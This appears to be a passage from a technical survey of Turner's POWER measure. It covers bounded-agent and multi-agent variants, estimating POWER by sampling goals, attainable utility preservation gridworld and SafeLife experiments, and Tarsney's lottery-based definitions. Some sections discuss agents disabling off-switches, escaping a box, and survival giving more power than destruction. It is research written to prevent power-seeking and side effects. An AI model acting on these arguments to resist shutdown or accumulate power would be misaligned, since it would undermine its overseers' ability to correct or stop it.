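Dropping the first part and counting only the gain from fitting the policy to the goal would remove too much, because the first part can also include the value of good decisions. Suppose a patient is equally likely to need a red medicine or a blue one, and the reward is 1 for having the right medicine and 0 otherwise. The four terminal states are a ward that supplies whichever medicine the patient needs, a room with only the red medicine, a room with only the blue, and an empty room. The table splits the first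 part into what the patient would get by acting at random and what the best single policy adds to that.

| Position | POWER | Acting at random | Added by the best single policy | Added by knowing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the ward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall with doors to the ward and the empty room | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hall with doors to the red and blue rooms | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three positions have the same POWER. In both halls, the patient's decision determines whether they get the medicine, but counting only the gain from knowing the goal would give the hall next to the ward a score of 0. The correction from *STARC*, with acting at random as the reference policy, gives both halls 0.5 and the ward 0, which is closer to Barry's definition.

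Whether fortune should count depends on what the measure is for. An assistant that will learn its goal later should prefer a dead end with a reward of 0.9 under every goal to a fork with a POWER of 2/3. A measure that left out fortune would lead it to choose the fork. POWER is therefore a good measure of how much a position is worth to an agent in the delayed-specification game. As a measure of control, it is reliable only when fortune is the same for all the states being compared. Otherwise, the objection seems right.

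Lukes and Haglund would draw the line between power and luck differently from Barry. Some theorists say that people favoured by social institutions are lucky because they get what they want without trying. Lukes and Haglund reply that calling this luck explains nothing and takes the politics out of it. They also reject the idea that people exercise power only through deliberate intervention. On their view, some of what Barry counts as luck could be power.

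Their argument is persuasive in the case of a landowner who gets the law's protection without asking for it. It is less persuasive in the case of an agent alone in a dead end that happens to suit its likely goal, since no institution put it there and nobody else is worse off. The split does not distinguish between these cases, because an MDP with one agent contains no institutions or other people.

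## Agents that are not optimal or not alone

POWER assumes that an agent would find the best policy for any goal. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues point out that this gives some odd results. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so by this measure anyone in a shop that sells tickets has the power to win, though hardly anyone would say that they do.

The objection depends on when the winner is determined. If a machine draws the numbers after sales close, every ticket has the same tiny probability of winning, and even the best policy gains almost nothing. But a scratch card's result is already printed under the foil, so which card wins is part of the state. An MDP assumes that the agent can see the full state, and optimal value also assumes that the agent knows where each action leads. The best policy therefore picks the winning card.

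*Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*, a talk that TurnTrout gave in June 2020, gives another example, in which a dozen soldiers are about to shoot someone. Human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate everyone watching. For almost any goal, the optimal policy starts with those twitches and then pursues the goal. The victim's average optimal value is therefore still high.

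### What this agent could do

Turner's favourite solution is to measure how well this particular agent could achieve many goals, instead of how well a perfect planner could in its place. In the talk, he models the agent as an algorithm that takes a history of observations and a goal, and produces a policy. One gives the algorithm many different goals and averages how well its policies achieve them. A person facing the soldiers would not find the right twitches for any goal, so the average is low.

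This also makes sense of power in a universe where everyone will take only one course of action. Power depends on what the same algorithm would do if it had a different goal, which is well defined even if the agent's goal never changes.

The formal version in the 2021 paper uses a function called pol. For each goal and discount rate, pol gives the policy that the agent would follow, which is roughly the best one it can think of. The new measure is

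POWER of s relative to pol = the average of (1−γ) × the value of pol's policy from the next state

The average covers the goals in D, the agent's possibly random first action, and the state it leads to. Starting from that state leaves out the present reward, as before. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

### A world with too many actions

Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with an agent whose number of actions is 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The agent starts in a lobby, where half the actions lead to a left room and half to a right room. In the left room, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. In the right room, one action leads to a third terminal state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth.

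An agent that explores at random soon learns how to reach both rooms and three of the terminal states, but it has no realistic chance of finding the other two. Even if it had made a trillion attempts per second since the Big Bang, it would have tried only a negligible fraction of the actions.

The table gives POWER relative to pol at each stage of learning, with uniform IID rewards and γ = 1.

| What the agent knows | Lobby | Left room | Right room |
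|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| One of the rare actions as well | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

At first the agent behaves the same way whatever its goal, so it gets the mean reward. Later, from the lobby, it can choose the best of three terminal states, then four, and finally all five. Ordinary POWER gives the last row's values from the beginning, whatever the agent knows.

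The ranking of the two rooms also reverses for an agent that doesn't know the rare actions, because the left room offers it two usable options and the right room only one. Ordinary POWER is higher in the right room when rewards are uniform and IID. A different D can favour the left room, but at least as many of its relabelled versions favour the right. An agent that wanted to keep its options open would still go left until it had found at least one of the two rare actions, since finding one makes the rooms equal.

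Turner argued on AXRP that an agent won't seek power through plans that are not "cognitively accessible" to it. A map of ordinary POWER can therefore show a strong attraction towards a state that the agent doesn't know how to use.

### When more options make things worse

Ordinary POWER never falls when an agent gains an option, because an optimal agent can ignore it, but POWER relative to pol can. Suppose an agent at the fork in the five-state world misunderstands its options and always settles in the worse of the two states. With uniform IID rewards, it gets 1/3 on average at the fork and 1/2 in the dead end, so it has more power in the dead end, where it has no choice.

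Under the new measure, an agent can also gain power by escaping. In the discussion after the talk, Rob Miles asked how power could change over time. If an agent in a box can think of a good plan for getting out, it seems to have the power already. Turner agreed that this is the big issue with optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs does not expect to gain power, but an agent that thought escape was too hard gains a lot of power when someone else opens the box.

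Suppose a prisoner's cell has a keypad, and the right four-digit code gives immediate access to any of three rooms outside. Some policy enters the right code at once, so with uniform IID rewards the prisoner's ordinary POWER is 4/5, the average of the best of four draws. If a guard then unlocks the door, POWER is still 4/5.

Now suppose the prisoner doesn't know the code and enters a random one at each step whenever one of the rooms would be better than the cell. At γ = 0.99, POWER relative to this behaviour rises from about 0.503 to 0.8 when the guard unlocks the door. That is much closer to what most people would say about being let out of prison.

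The improvement disappears at γ = 1, where delay does not reduce value. A prisoner who keeps guessing will eventually find the code, so POWER is already 4/5 before the guard comes. POWER distinguishes knowing the code from guessing it only if γ is below 1 or the number of guesses is limited.

### The cost of including skill

Power now depends on the agent's skill and knowledge as well as its position. A locksmith has more power than a tourist in the same locked room, which seems right because the locksmith can do more. The two heirs in the earlier case, by contrast, had the same abilities and differed only in patience. But if power depends on skill and knowledge, nobody can calculate the power of a position from the map alone.

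An agent can also lose skill while its position stays the same. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* describes a driver who follows an assistant's directions for a year and can no longer work out the route alone. The driver's ordinary POWER is unchanged because the roads are the same. But if the assistant stops working, the driver's POWER relative to what they can do unaided is lower than it was a year earlier.

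The formal definition does not handle learning well. The function pol returns a stationary policy, which responds only to the present state, so the agent can't improve unless the state includes what it has learned. A prisoner who keeps a list of failed codes needs about 5,000 attempts on average, compared with 10,000 for one who guesses without a record. The modeller has to make the list part of the state, which greatly increases the number of states. The version in the talk avoids this by giving the algorithm the whole history.

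A harder problem is that pol must specify what an agent would do with goals it does not have. Daniel Filan raised this after the talk, using the example of a system trained to play an Atari game. The trained system may have a goal somewhere in its neural network, but it has no obvious input for a different one. Turner replied that separating the goal from the algorithm is a useful abstraction for understanding what people mean by power, but agreed that the problem would be a real worry for anyone trying to implement the measure.

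The same difficulty arises with people. A violinist given the goal of winning chess tournaments might keep the same memory and habits but find chess boring, or might become fascinated by it and practise all day. The measure has to specify which of these changes come with the new goal. Assuming the violinist's present skills and full motivation seems closest to the ordinary idea of ability, though such a person may never exist.

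Ben Pace asked how to tell which policies a person can find. Turner suggested giving the algorithm a limited history or stopping its search after a certain time, and said he had no clean answer yet. Any such limit affects how much power the person is found to have. Someone with a minute to think has less power than they would with a week, even if they then act over the same period.

Another complication is circularity when an AI system uses the measure to regulate itself. A reader of the talk proposed penalizing the system for changes in how well it expects it would achieve various goals. This penalty depends on what the system would do later, which in turn depends on the penalty. Suppose the system considers taking one step towards a button that would make it omnipotent. If it expects this step to lead to further steps towards the button, the penalty is large. But if the step is also on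 the way to its assigned goal, the system may expect the penalty to stop it from going further, and then the penalty is small.

### Ways to specify a limited agent

Filan's problem is less serious for systems that take a goal as an input. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent of this kind by a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth. For goals up to that depth, δ limits how far the agent's chance of success can fall short of an optimal agent's. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), allows the limit to cover only a chosen set of goals, but requires it to hold from every state.

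A limit like this can be enough to rank two positions even if we don't know pol exactly. Suppose an optimal agent achieves the chosen goals with an average probability of 0.7 from one position and 0.6 from another. If δ is 0.05, the bounded agent achieves them with a probability of at least 0.65 from the first position and at most 0.6 from the second, so the order is the same. But this only works for goals the agent is good at. In the world with too many actions, an agent that doesn't know the rare actions would always fail at two of the five goals of reaching a terminal state.

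Another approach is to assume that the agent makes random mistakes, and that costly ones are less likely. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) does this in an appendix that connects empowerment with power over goals. It assumes that a language model agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses a sequence of actions with a probability proportional to

e^(β × the expected reward of the sequence)

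At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it approaches optimal behaviour.

The choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent depend on the scale of its rewards. Suppose it chooses between two terminal rooms with rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and β = 1 applies to the reward per step. It picks the better room 65% of the time and gets about 0.59 on average. If both rewards are ten times as large, it picks the better room 99.8% of the time and its average reward rises more than tenfold, to about 7.99. For an optimal agent, multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies POWER by exactly ten. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, it also makes the agent more likely to choose the higher reward, unless β is divided by ten.

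*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) limits the work an agent can do, including reading observations, computing and updating its beliefs. A stored intermediate result or a learned way of evaluating options can then let the agent reach a target it otherwise couldn't within the same limit. On this view, a notebook or a half-finished calculation can be a source of power, just as money can. Ordinary POWER doesn't count such aids because it assumes an optimal agent, which already knows anything they could help it work out.

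### Adding other people

So far the agent has been alone, as in the mazes of Harris and Suo's single-agent experiments. When other agents are present, how well it can do depends on how they act. If their policies are fixed, one can treat those agents as part of the environment and apply the usual definition. Other drivers, for example, become moving obstacles with known habits. But this requires choosing which policies to fix.

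midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, start with a team working on a project. The team might ask one member what they want and carry it out without fail, which gives that member the best possible result. Or it might spend the meeting breaking that member's knees and laptop. Usually the others are pursuing goals of their own, which partly agree with that member's. The username midco belongs to Jacob Stavrianos, who did the research under Turner's mentorship.

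Their definition uses a Bayesian game, a standard model in which players have private information. Each player first receives a type, which here represents a goal. The players know the probabilities of the types but see only their own. They then act at the same time, and each gets a reward that depends on their own type and everyone's actions. A player's strategy says how to act for each type, possibly at random. Given everyone's strategies,

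POWER of a player = the average over the player's types of the best expected reward against the others' strategies

This is again an average of a maximum, but without states or a discount rate. The other players' strategies take the place of the agent's position in an MDP.

One limitation is that other players can't see a player's type, so they can respond to it only if it is correlated with their own types. Suppose a café customer is equally likely to want tea or coffee, gets a reward of 1 for the right drink, and can only wait. If the waiter always brings tea, the customer's POWER is 1/2. If the waiter's type indicates what the customer wants and the waiter acts on it, the customer's POWER is 1. Much real power consists of being able to tell other people what one wants, so a model that leaves out communication can badly underestimate power.

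### A game of pennies

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to a fixed number c, so one player can gain only if others lose. midco and TurnTrout prove that the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing just their own strategy.

A small game shows how the total can be larger. Anna and Ben each put down a penny, showing heads or tails. Beforehand, a coin toss that both of them see decides who wins if the pennies match, and the other wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, so c = 1.

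| Anna's strategy | Ben's strategy | Anna's POWER | Ben's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Random | Always heads | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Random | Random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first row, each player could win every time by exploiting the other's habit. When Anna starts choosing at random, Ben can no longer do this, so his POWER falls to 1/2. Anna's stays at 1 because Ben still always plays heads. Only the last row is a Nash equilibrium.

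The proof follows the same reasoning. A player's best reply earns at least as much as the strategy the player actually uses, and the actual rewards add up to c. So

total POWER = c + the total that players lose by not using their best replies

The last term is zero exactly when every player is using a best reply. If one player makes a mistake, that player could have earned more by correcting it and the others could have earned more by exploiting it, so the total can count the same reward twice.

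midco and TurnTrout connect this result with competition between advanced agents. As players get better, they leave fewer mistakes to exploit, and POWER becomes scarcer. But a fall in POWER need not mean that anyone ends up worse off. Anna and Ben each win half their games in all three rows. Ben loses an opportunity when Anna improves, but it is one he was not using.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that this definition gives players more total power the worse they all play. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that a share would hide a real change in the total, and that our intuitions about power may be wrong here. Shares also do not seem to help much in the pennies example. In the second row, Anna would have two thirds of the power and Ben one third, although they win equally often.

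More strangely, a player's own skill makes no difference to their POWER. midco and TurnTrout give the example of two chess beginners. Either could easily beat the other with optimal play, so each has the power to win. But neither knows the optimal strategy, so the lottery objection applies here too.

One could apply the earlier solution but replace the best reply with what the player would actually do. In a constant-sum game the total would then always be c, however badly people played, which addresses Kokotajlo's point. But a player's strategy already specifies what they do for each type, so the result is just their average reward, which leaves out opportunities they could easily learn to take. A useful measure would lie between this average and the one based on best replies, for example by letting each beginner search a few moves ahead.

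midco and TurnTrout suspect that if all players have identical rewards, their total POWER is as high as it can be. This needs a further condition, because players with identical rewards may still be unable to coordinate on the best outcome. Suppose two drivers both get 1 if they both keep left, 0.5 if they both keep right, and 0 otherwise. If both keep right, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 0.5 even though 1 is possible. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats identical rewards and constant-sum games as the two extremes of a general relationship between alignment and the scarcity of POWER.

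### What others do and what they might do

A reader of the Bayesian-game post complained that one now has to know the other players' strategies. One way to derive them is from an equilibrium, but a game can have several equilibria, as with the two drivers. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* instead calculates people's power from a model of how they behave.

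Because the definition holds everyone else's strategy fixed, it also leaves out the power to change those strategies. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. One driver can force the other to swerve by convincing them that he has torn off his own steering wheel. Turner acknowledged that the definition doesn't cover this kind of power. To include it, the model would have to let players observe each other's commitments and respond to them.

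Turner first thought of defining power as the ability to get one's way against everyone else's best efforts, but decided that this wasn't quite right. The definition avoids having to predict anyone's behavior, and it gives Anna and Ben 1/2 each in every row of the table, since either can guarantee that by choosing at random. But in the team example, it would mean always assuming the meeting with the broken knees. It would also give almost anyone on a busy street very little power, because the people nearby could stop them from doing nearly anything.

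That assumption makes more sense when the other agent might be hostile. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* defines a person's power beside an AI adviser as what the person can guarantee for each goal, whatever the adviser says. Suppose someone follows the advice in 30% of rounds, and would earn 1 per round without it but 0 by following bad advice. If the adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway, the person earns 1 per round, and calculating their power with the adviser's actual policy held fixed also gives 1. The person can guarantee an average of only 0.7, because the adviser could start giving bad advice at any time.

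## Computing the measure and sampling goals

Most of the POWER values so far come from worlds small enough to work out by hand. In larger worlds, averaging over goals is the difficult part, because uniform IID rewards allow infinitely many reward functions. Turner's thesis gives an exact method, a shortcut for tree-shaped worlds, and a way to estimate POWER from a random sample of goals.

### Sorting goals by their best policy

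A world with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state, and every goal has a best policy among them. One can therefore sort the goals into regions according to which visit distribution f is best. Within a region, optimal value is the single dot product f · r, and adding up the regions gives the exact average:

average optimal value = the sum, over all f, of the integral of f · r over the goals for which f is best

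At the shuttle in the five-state world, only the rewards of the shuttle and the stopover matter, so uniform IID goals fill a square with sides of length 1. The diagonal cuts the square into two regions. In one, the shuttle has the higher reward, and the agent stays and earns 2/3 per step on average. In the other, the stopover has the higher reward, and the agent alternates, earning an average of 2/3 at the stopover and 1/3 at the shuttle. Each region holds half the goals, so

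POWER = 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × (2/3 + γ/3)/(1+γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ)

This method soon becomes impractical. A 3×3 grid already has 103,680 policies, and the 31-cell maze from Harris and Suo's experiments has more than two billion. Many of these policies are dominated or lead to the same visits, but integrals over the remaining regions are still hard to compute because the regions lie in a space with 31 dimensions, one for each cell's reward.

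### Multiplying probabilities

If an agent's options depend on separate, independent rewards, there is no need to work out the regions. The best option scores below a number v only if every option does, and the probabilities of independent events multiply:

chance that the best score is below v = F₁(v) × F₂(v) × …

Here F₁(v) is the chance that the first option scores below v, and so on. POWER is the mean of the resulting distribution.

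In Turner's earlier example of a choice among three permanent states, the chances are v, v and v², so their product is v⁴. The corresponding density is 4v³, and the mean is

POWER = ∫ v × 4v³ dv = ∫ 4v⁴ dv = 4/5, with v running from 0 to 1

In a tree, one can compute the distribution of optimal value by working backwards from the terminal states, adding each state's own reward. Where branches meet, one multiplies the probabilities that each branch's optimal value is at most v. Suppose one door leads to a terminal room and another to a landing with two terminal rooms. At γ = 1 the landing's own reward doesn't count. If rewards are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the probability is v for the first door and v² for the second, so the product is v³ and POWER is 3/4.

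The shortcut fails when two options share a state. Both policies at the shuttle visit the shuttle, so their scores tend to be high or low together. Multiplying their chances would give a POWER of about 0.65 at γ = 1, instead of the correct 7/12, or about 0.58. This problem occurs throughout mazes because different routes pass through the same cells.

Counting reachable states can give bounds on POWER. When actions have certain outcomes and rewards are IID, the agent's reward at step t is at most the highest reward among the states it can reach in exactly t steps. From a corner of the 3×3 grid, the agent can reach three cells in one step, six in two, eight in three and all nine after that. With uniform rewards and γ = 1/2, the corner's POWER is therefore at most about 0.81. It is at least 0.75, because the agent can move to the best of the three cells it can reach in one step and stay there.

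### How many goals to sample

Sampling works in any finite world. One draws n reward functions from D, computes the optimal value for each, subtracts the present reward, rescales as usual and averages the results. Harris made the maze maps this way, using value iteration to compute the optimal values for each goal. Value iteration starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly improves the guesses by looking one step ahead.

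Turner uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random numbers, to limit the error. If all rewards lie between b and c,

chance of an error of ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2nε²/(c−b)²)

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and someone wants an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. With n sampled goals, the bound on the probability of an error of at least 0.05 is 2e^(−0.005n). This bound is at most 0.05 when n is at least ln(40)/0.005, or about 737.8, so 738 goals are enough.

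The formula does not depend on the number of states, so 738 goals are enough to estimate the measure at any one state, however large the world. Getting every state right at once takes somewhat more. Adding up the chances of error across states gives 1,425 goals for the 31 cells of the maze and 3,501 for a world with a million states. Halving the error, by contrast, takes four times as many goals.

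Comparing cells on the same sampled goals gives their differences in POWER more precisely than estimating each cell separately. This matters in a maze where POWER at γ = 0.99 varies by only about 0.03, less than the 0.05 error in each estimate. Value iteration solves a goal for every cell at once, so the same goals can be used throughout. If an agent can step either way between two cells, their scores for any one goal differ by at most 1−γ, or 0.01. The difference therefore lies in a range 0.02 wide, and the same 738 goals give its average to within 0.001.

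POWER is harder to estimate precisely enough to compare states when rewards are rare. In the earlier example where each state had a 1% chance of a reward, the crossroads had a POWER of about 0.027 and the ferry 0.020. By the formula, bringing each estimate within half that gap takes about 140,000 sampled goals. This is an overestimate because the formula doesn't account for nearly all the scores being close to zero, but a few hundred goals would still not be enough.

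### The cost of solving each goal

The formula gives the number of goals to sample but leaves out the work of solving each one. For a fixed γ below 1, that work grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, and Turner concludes that one can approximate POWER efficiently. He conjectures, but doesn't prove, that one can also compute it efficiently. In the maze at γ = 0.99, value iteration needs about 460 sweeps through the cells to bring the error for one goal down to 0.01. For 738 goals, that means checking roughly 50 million moves, which a laptop can do easily.

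The number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. When Harris put a second agent in the maze, the 31 cells became 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. With five agents there would be almost 29 million. Value iteration has to visit every state, so even a running time polynomial in the number of states can still be too slow when several things in the world move independently.

In such worlds, one has to train an agent on each goal and accept an imperfect policy. Sampling more goals does not correct the resulting error. If trained agents get 80% of the optimal reward on every goal, a state with a POWER of 0.75 will appear to have 0.60. The estimate is closer to POWER relative to pol, which measures what a particular agent would achieve.

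All of these methods also need a model of the world. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested whether language models could write one from a description. Five language models each modelled nine simple games three times. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a check for completeness and consistency, but only 28 of those exactly matched the structure of a reference model. The most common error was added structure. Some of the mismatches may be harmless for other uses, because the comparison also counts splitting one state into two as a mismatch, but such a split matters for POWER under IID rewards, as the example of the lamp in the dead end showed.

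### Thirty goals, or five

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner's method for limiting side effects, uses far fewer goals than the formula asks for. The designer supplies a few auxiliary goals, and at each step the agent compares acting with doing nothing:

penalty = |Q₁(action) − Q₁(nothing)| + |Q₂(action) − Q₂(nothing)| + …

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

Q₁(action) is the attainable utility for the first auxiliary goal if the agent takes that action first. The scale is usually the sum of the attainable utilities after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If finishing the task ends the episode, the agent can earn nothing more for any auxiliary goal, so the penalty equals the scale and a task reward of 1 becomes 1 − λ. An agent with λ above 1 will therefore never finish the task.

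*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) tested the method in five small gridworlds, with λ at 0.67 and 30 auxiliary goals that gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Each world offered a different way to go wrong:

- pushing a crate into a corner for good
- bumping into a person
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
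- blocking a pallet on its way to someone

An agent without the penalty failed the first three tests. The full version of AUP passed all five, and the results from the other versions show which parts of the design mattered.

| Version | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Full AUP, which looks several steps ahead | None |
| Looks one step ahead | Off-switch |
| Compares with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
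| Compares with never having acted at all | Vase |
| Penalizes only losses | Off-switch |

If the penalty is based on a comparison with never having acted, the agent is penalized for as long as the rescued vase stays intact, because the vase would otherwise have broken. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back. The one-step version, which compares acting with doing nothing for a single step, fails because the agent would still have time to disable the switch after that step. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 at every step the agent stays on, the penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. With γ at 0.996, comparing with an actual shutdown would make the penalty 250.

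Turner also varied the number of auxiliary goals and found that five were enough to avoid wedging the crate. Five would be far too few to estimate POWER. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error is below about 0.6 with 95% confidence for five goals and below about 0.25 for 30, on a scale from 0 to 1.

AUP only has to detect important changes, which is much easier than measuring POWER. If an action reduces attainable utility for 90% of goals, the chance that none of five random goals is affected is only 1 in 100,000. If the action affects just 10% of goals, the chance of sampling at least one affected goal is 41% with five goals and 96% with thirty. Turner suspects that optimal values rise and fall together across most goals, so protecting a few random ones usually protects the goal the designers intended.

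### A single goal in SafeLife

The gridworlds had dozens of states. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner and co-authors tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned reward for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Its reward did not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed those patterns.

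In the main experiments, the researchers used only one auxiliary goal, because learning the attainable utility for dozens of random goals would have taken far too long. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used what it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input, to reduce each view of the game to a single number. That number was the reward for the auxiliary goal. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could do at this goal, and usually another 3.9 million learning its task with the penalty.

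The baseline was PPO, a standard training method, with no penalty. AUP had 28% of PPO's side effects on the easiest building task. On one where new cells appeared at random, it had 39% of PPO's side effects and earned 11% more reward. AUP did less well on the other two tasks. When the job was to remove red cells, it reduced side effects by only about a quarter. In a building task with more green cells, it had 63% of PPO's side effects and earned less reward.

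A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting layout prevented more side effects on those two tasks but also reduced the reward. When new cells kept appearing, an agent with that penalty usually earned no reward.

These results are impressive for a single goal, but the goal was not a typical draw from a uniform IID distribution. The autoencoder had learned from the game's patterns, so similar scenes were likely to get similar rewards. When the researchers used a random formula instead, side effects were worse on the first three tasks. The results with four or eight auxiliary goals surprised Turner, because extra goals had made the gridworld agents safer without hurting their performance, and he could not explain the difference. The experiments therefore support using a well-chosen goal more than using any random one.

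Later work has mostly moved away from computing attainable utility for random goals. *Be Considerate* (2021) has the agent also consider what others will be able to do in future. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the attainable utilities with scores from any set of evaluators, such as small language models. This avoids the computation needed to solve goals, but the penalty no longer necessarily measures what the agent could achieve. For agents built on language models, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly looked at side effects during evaluation, for example by replacing real tools with simulated ones.

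### Gains and losses that do not cancel

AUP's penalty differs from a penalty on changes in POWER, though the two are easy to confuse. Because POWER is an average over goals, a gain for one goal can cancel a loss for another. AUP prevents this by taking the absolute value of each goal's change before adding them up. Turner proves that the average absolute change in optimal value is always at least as large as the change in average optimal value.

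The two can differ greatly. The table compares what happens when an agent does nothing and when it acts, using uniform IID rewards and leaving out the present reward, as POWER does. The second dead end is a separate terminal state with its own reward.

| If it does nothing | If it acts | Change in POWER | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | Second dead end | 0 | 1/3 |
| Dead end | Fork | +1/6 | 1/3 |
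| Fork | Dead end | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| Fork | The fork's own branch | −1/6 | 1/6 |

Swapping one dead end for another leaves POWER unchanged, but the average absolute change is as large as for gaining or losing a fork. The last two rows have the same loss of POWER, but one has twice the absolute change of the other. An agent that moves to the fork's own branch only loses an option, so it does no better on any goal and the two measures agree. An agent that ends up in the dead end instead does better on a third of the goals, and AUP counts those gains as well as the losses.

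This is a sensible choice for preventing side effects, because the designers have one true goal, even if they can't yet write it down, and gains for other goals don't make up for a loss on that one. Counting gains also gives the agent a reason to leave its off-switch working. Avoiding shutdown lets the agent do better at almost every auxiliary goal, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from disabling the switch.

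Ordinary movement still incurs only a small penalty. If an agent can step back and forth between two states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average absolute difference in optimal value between the states is at most 1. By comparison, the largest conceivable difference is 250 when γ is 0.996.

Turner and his co-authors had conjectured that AUP protected the green cells in SafeLife because destroying them lowers POWER. The main SafeLife experiments can't settle this. They used only one auxiliary goal, so no changes could cancel across goals, and averaging before taking the absolute change would have given the same penalty. The gridworlds and the SafeLife runs with several auxiliary goals could have distinguished the two penalties, but none of the versions tested averaged first.

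## Definitions that replace the average

POWER averages over all goals, so a gain for one goal can hide a loss for another. Two newer definitions combine goals differently. One ranks a position above another only when it is at least as good for every goal. The other counts the goals a person can attain and gives more weight to those they can attain reliably.

### Positions as sets of lotteries

The first definition comes from the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, an agent moves through a decision tree, where its choices and chance events lead to one of a fixed list of final outcomes. A strategy for making the choices gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery and treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about. Under his simplest relation, inclusion, position A gives at least as much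 power as position B if every lottery available at B is also available at A. Position A gives strictly more power if it also offers lotteries that B does not.

From any state of an MDP, each policy also gives a lottery over states. Its probabilities are the policy's discounted visits to each state, with the present visit left out and the rest scaled to add up to 1, as in POWER. An agent can mix two policies by tossing a coin at the start. The table shows the lotteries in the five-state world when γ is 0.9, including those that start from the stopover and the branch.

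| Start | Lotteries available |
|---|---|
| Dead end | 100% dead end |
| Shuttle | 0 to 53% stopover, the rest shuttle |
| Stopover | 0 to 47% stopover, the rest shuttle |
| Fork | 0 to 100% branch, the rest fork |
| Branch | 100% branch |

Inclusion ranks the shuttle above the stopover, because an agent at the stopover must move to the shuttle next. It also ranks the fork above the branch. The other eight pairs stay unranked, including the fork and the dead end, which have no lottery in common.

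When the lotteries available at A include all those available at B, an agent at A can choose the lottery that would be best at B, whatever its goal. It can therefore expect at least as much reward at A as at B, so the average over goals is at least as high at A under every distribution D.

If B offers a lottery that A lacks, B is better than A for some goal. With three outcomes, each lottery corresponds to a point in a triangle. A's lotteries form a region without dents or holes, because the agent can mix any two of them, and B's extra lottery is a point outside that region. A straight line therefore separates the point from the region. If expected reward rises steadily across that line towards the point, B's extra lottery is better than any lottery at A. Tarsney uses the general form of this argument, the hyperplane separation theorem, to show that extra lotteries are strictly better for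 some goals. If D contains only such a goal, B has more POWER than A.

One state has at least as much POWER as another under every D exactly when inclusion holds. For the fork and the dead end, the goal of being in the dead end reverses the order. If a one-way door led from the fork into the dead end, an agent at the fork could attain that goal too, and inclusion would rank the fork first.

Tarsney makes a similar point about survival. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery over what happens without it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives at least as much power as destruction.

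Free information also fits the definition. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. An agent that has to guess has a 50% chance of winning whichever door it picks. If it can look first, it can choose any chance of winning from 0 to 100%, because it can ignore what it saw or deliberately pick the wrong door.

Both examples are idealized, as Tarsney admits. In most real choices, each option closes off something the other would leave open, so inclusion doesn't rank either above the other.

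### Stronger relations and relabelled outcomes

If A offers every lottery that B does, an agent never does worse by choosing A, but the extra lotteries may be useless for many goals. Tarsney's second relation, interiority, requires all of B's lotteries to lie strictly inside A's set. For example, if there are three prizes, B might fix the chance of each at 1/3, while A lets the agent raise the chance of any one prize to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Unless the agent values all three prizes equally, it does strictly better at A.

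Such an agent would also take a risk to move from B to A. If it wants only the first prize, the move raises its chance from 1/3 to 1/2, so it is worth making unless it carries a risk of more than 1/3 of ending up with nothing. This is part of Tarsney's answer to Gallow, who points out that some definitions of power make it true by definition that power is useful. Tarsney concedes that his proofs are elementary, but they show that agents with very different goals would give something up for the same kind of position.

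Both relations also have a version that ignores which outcomes the agent can influence. A's set then only has to contain a copy of B's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, much as Turner and colleagues relabel states. This version ranks many more pairs, but it requires an assumption about goals. Tarsney imagines a random agent whose goal is drawn from an unknown distribution that treats all outcomes alike, gives some probability to every region of possible goals, and gives none to complete indifference.

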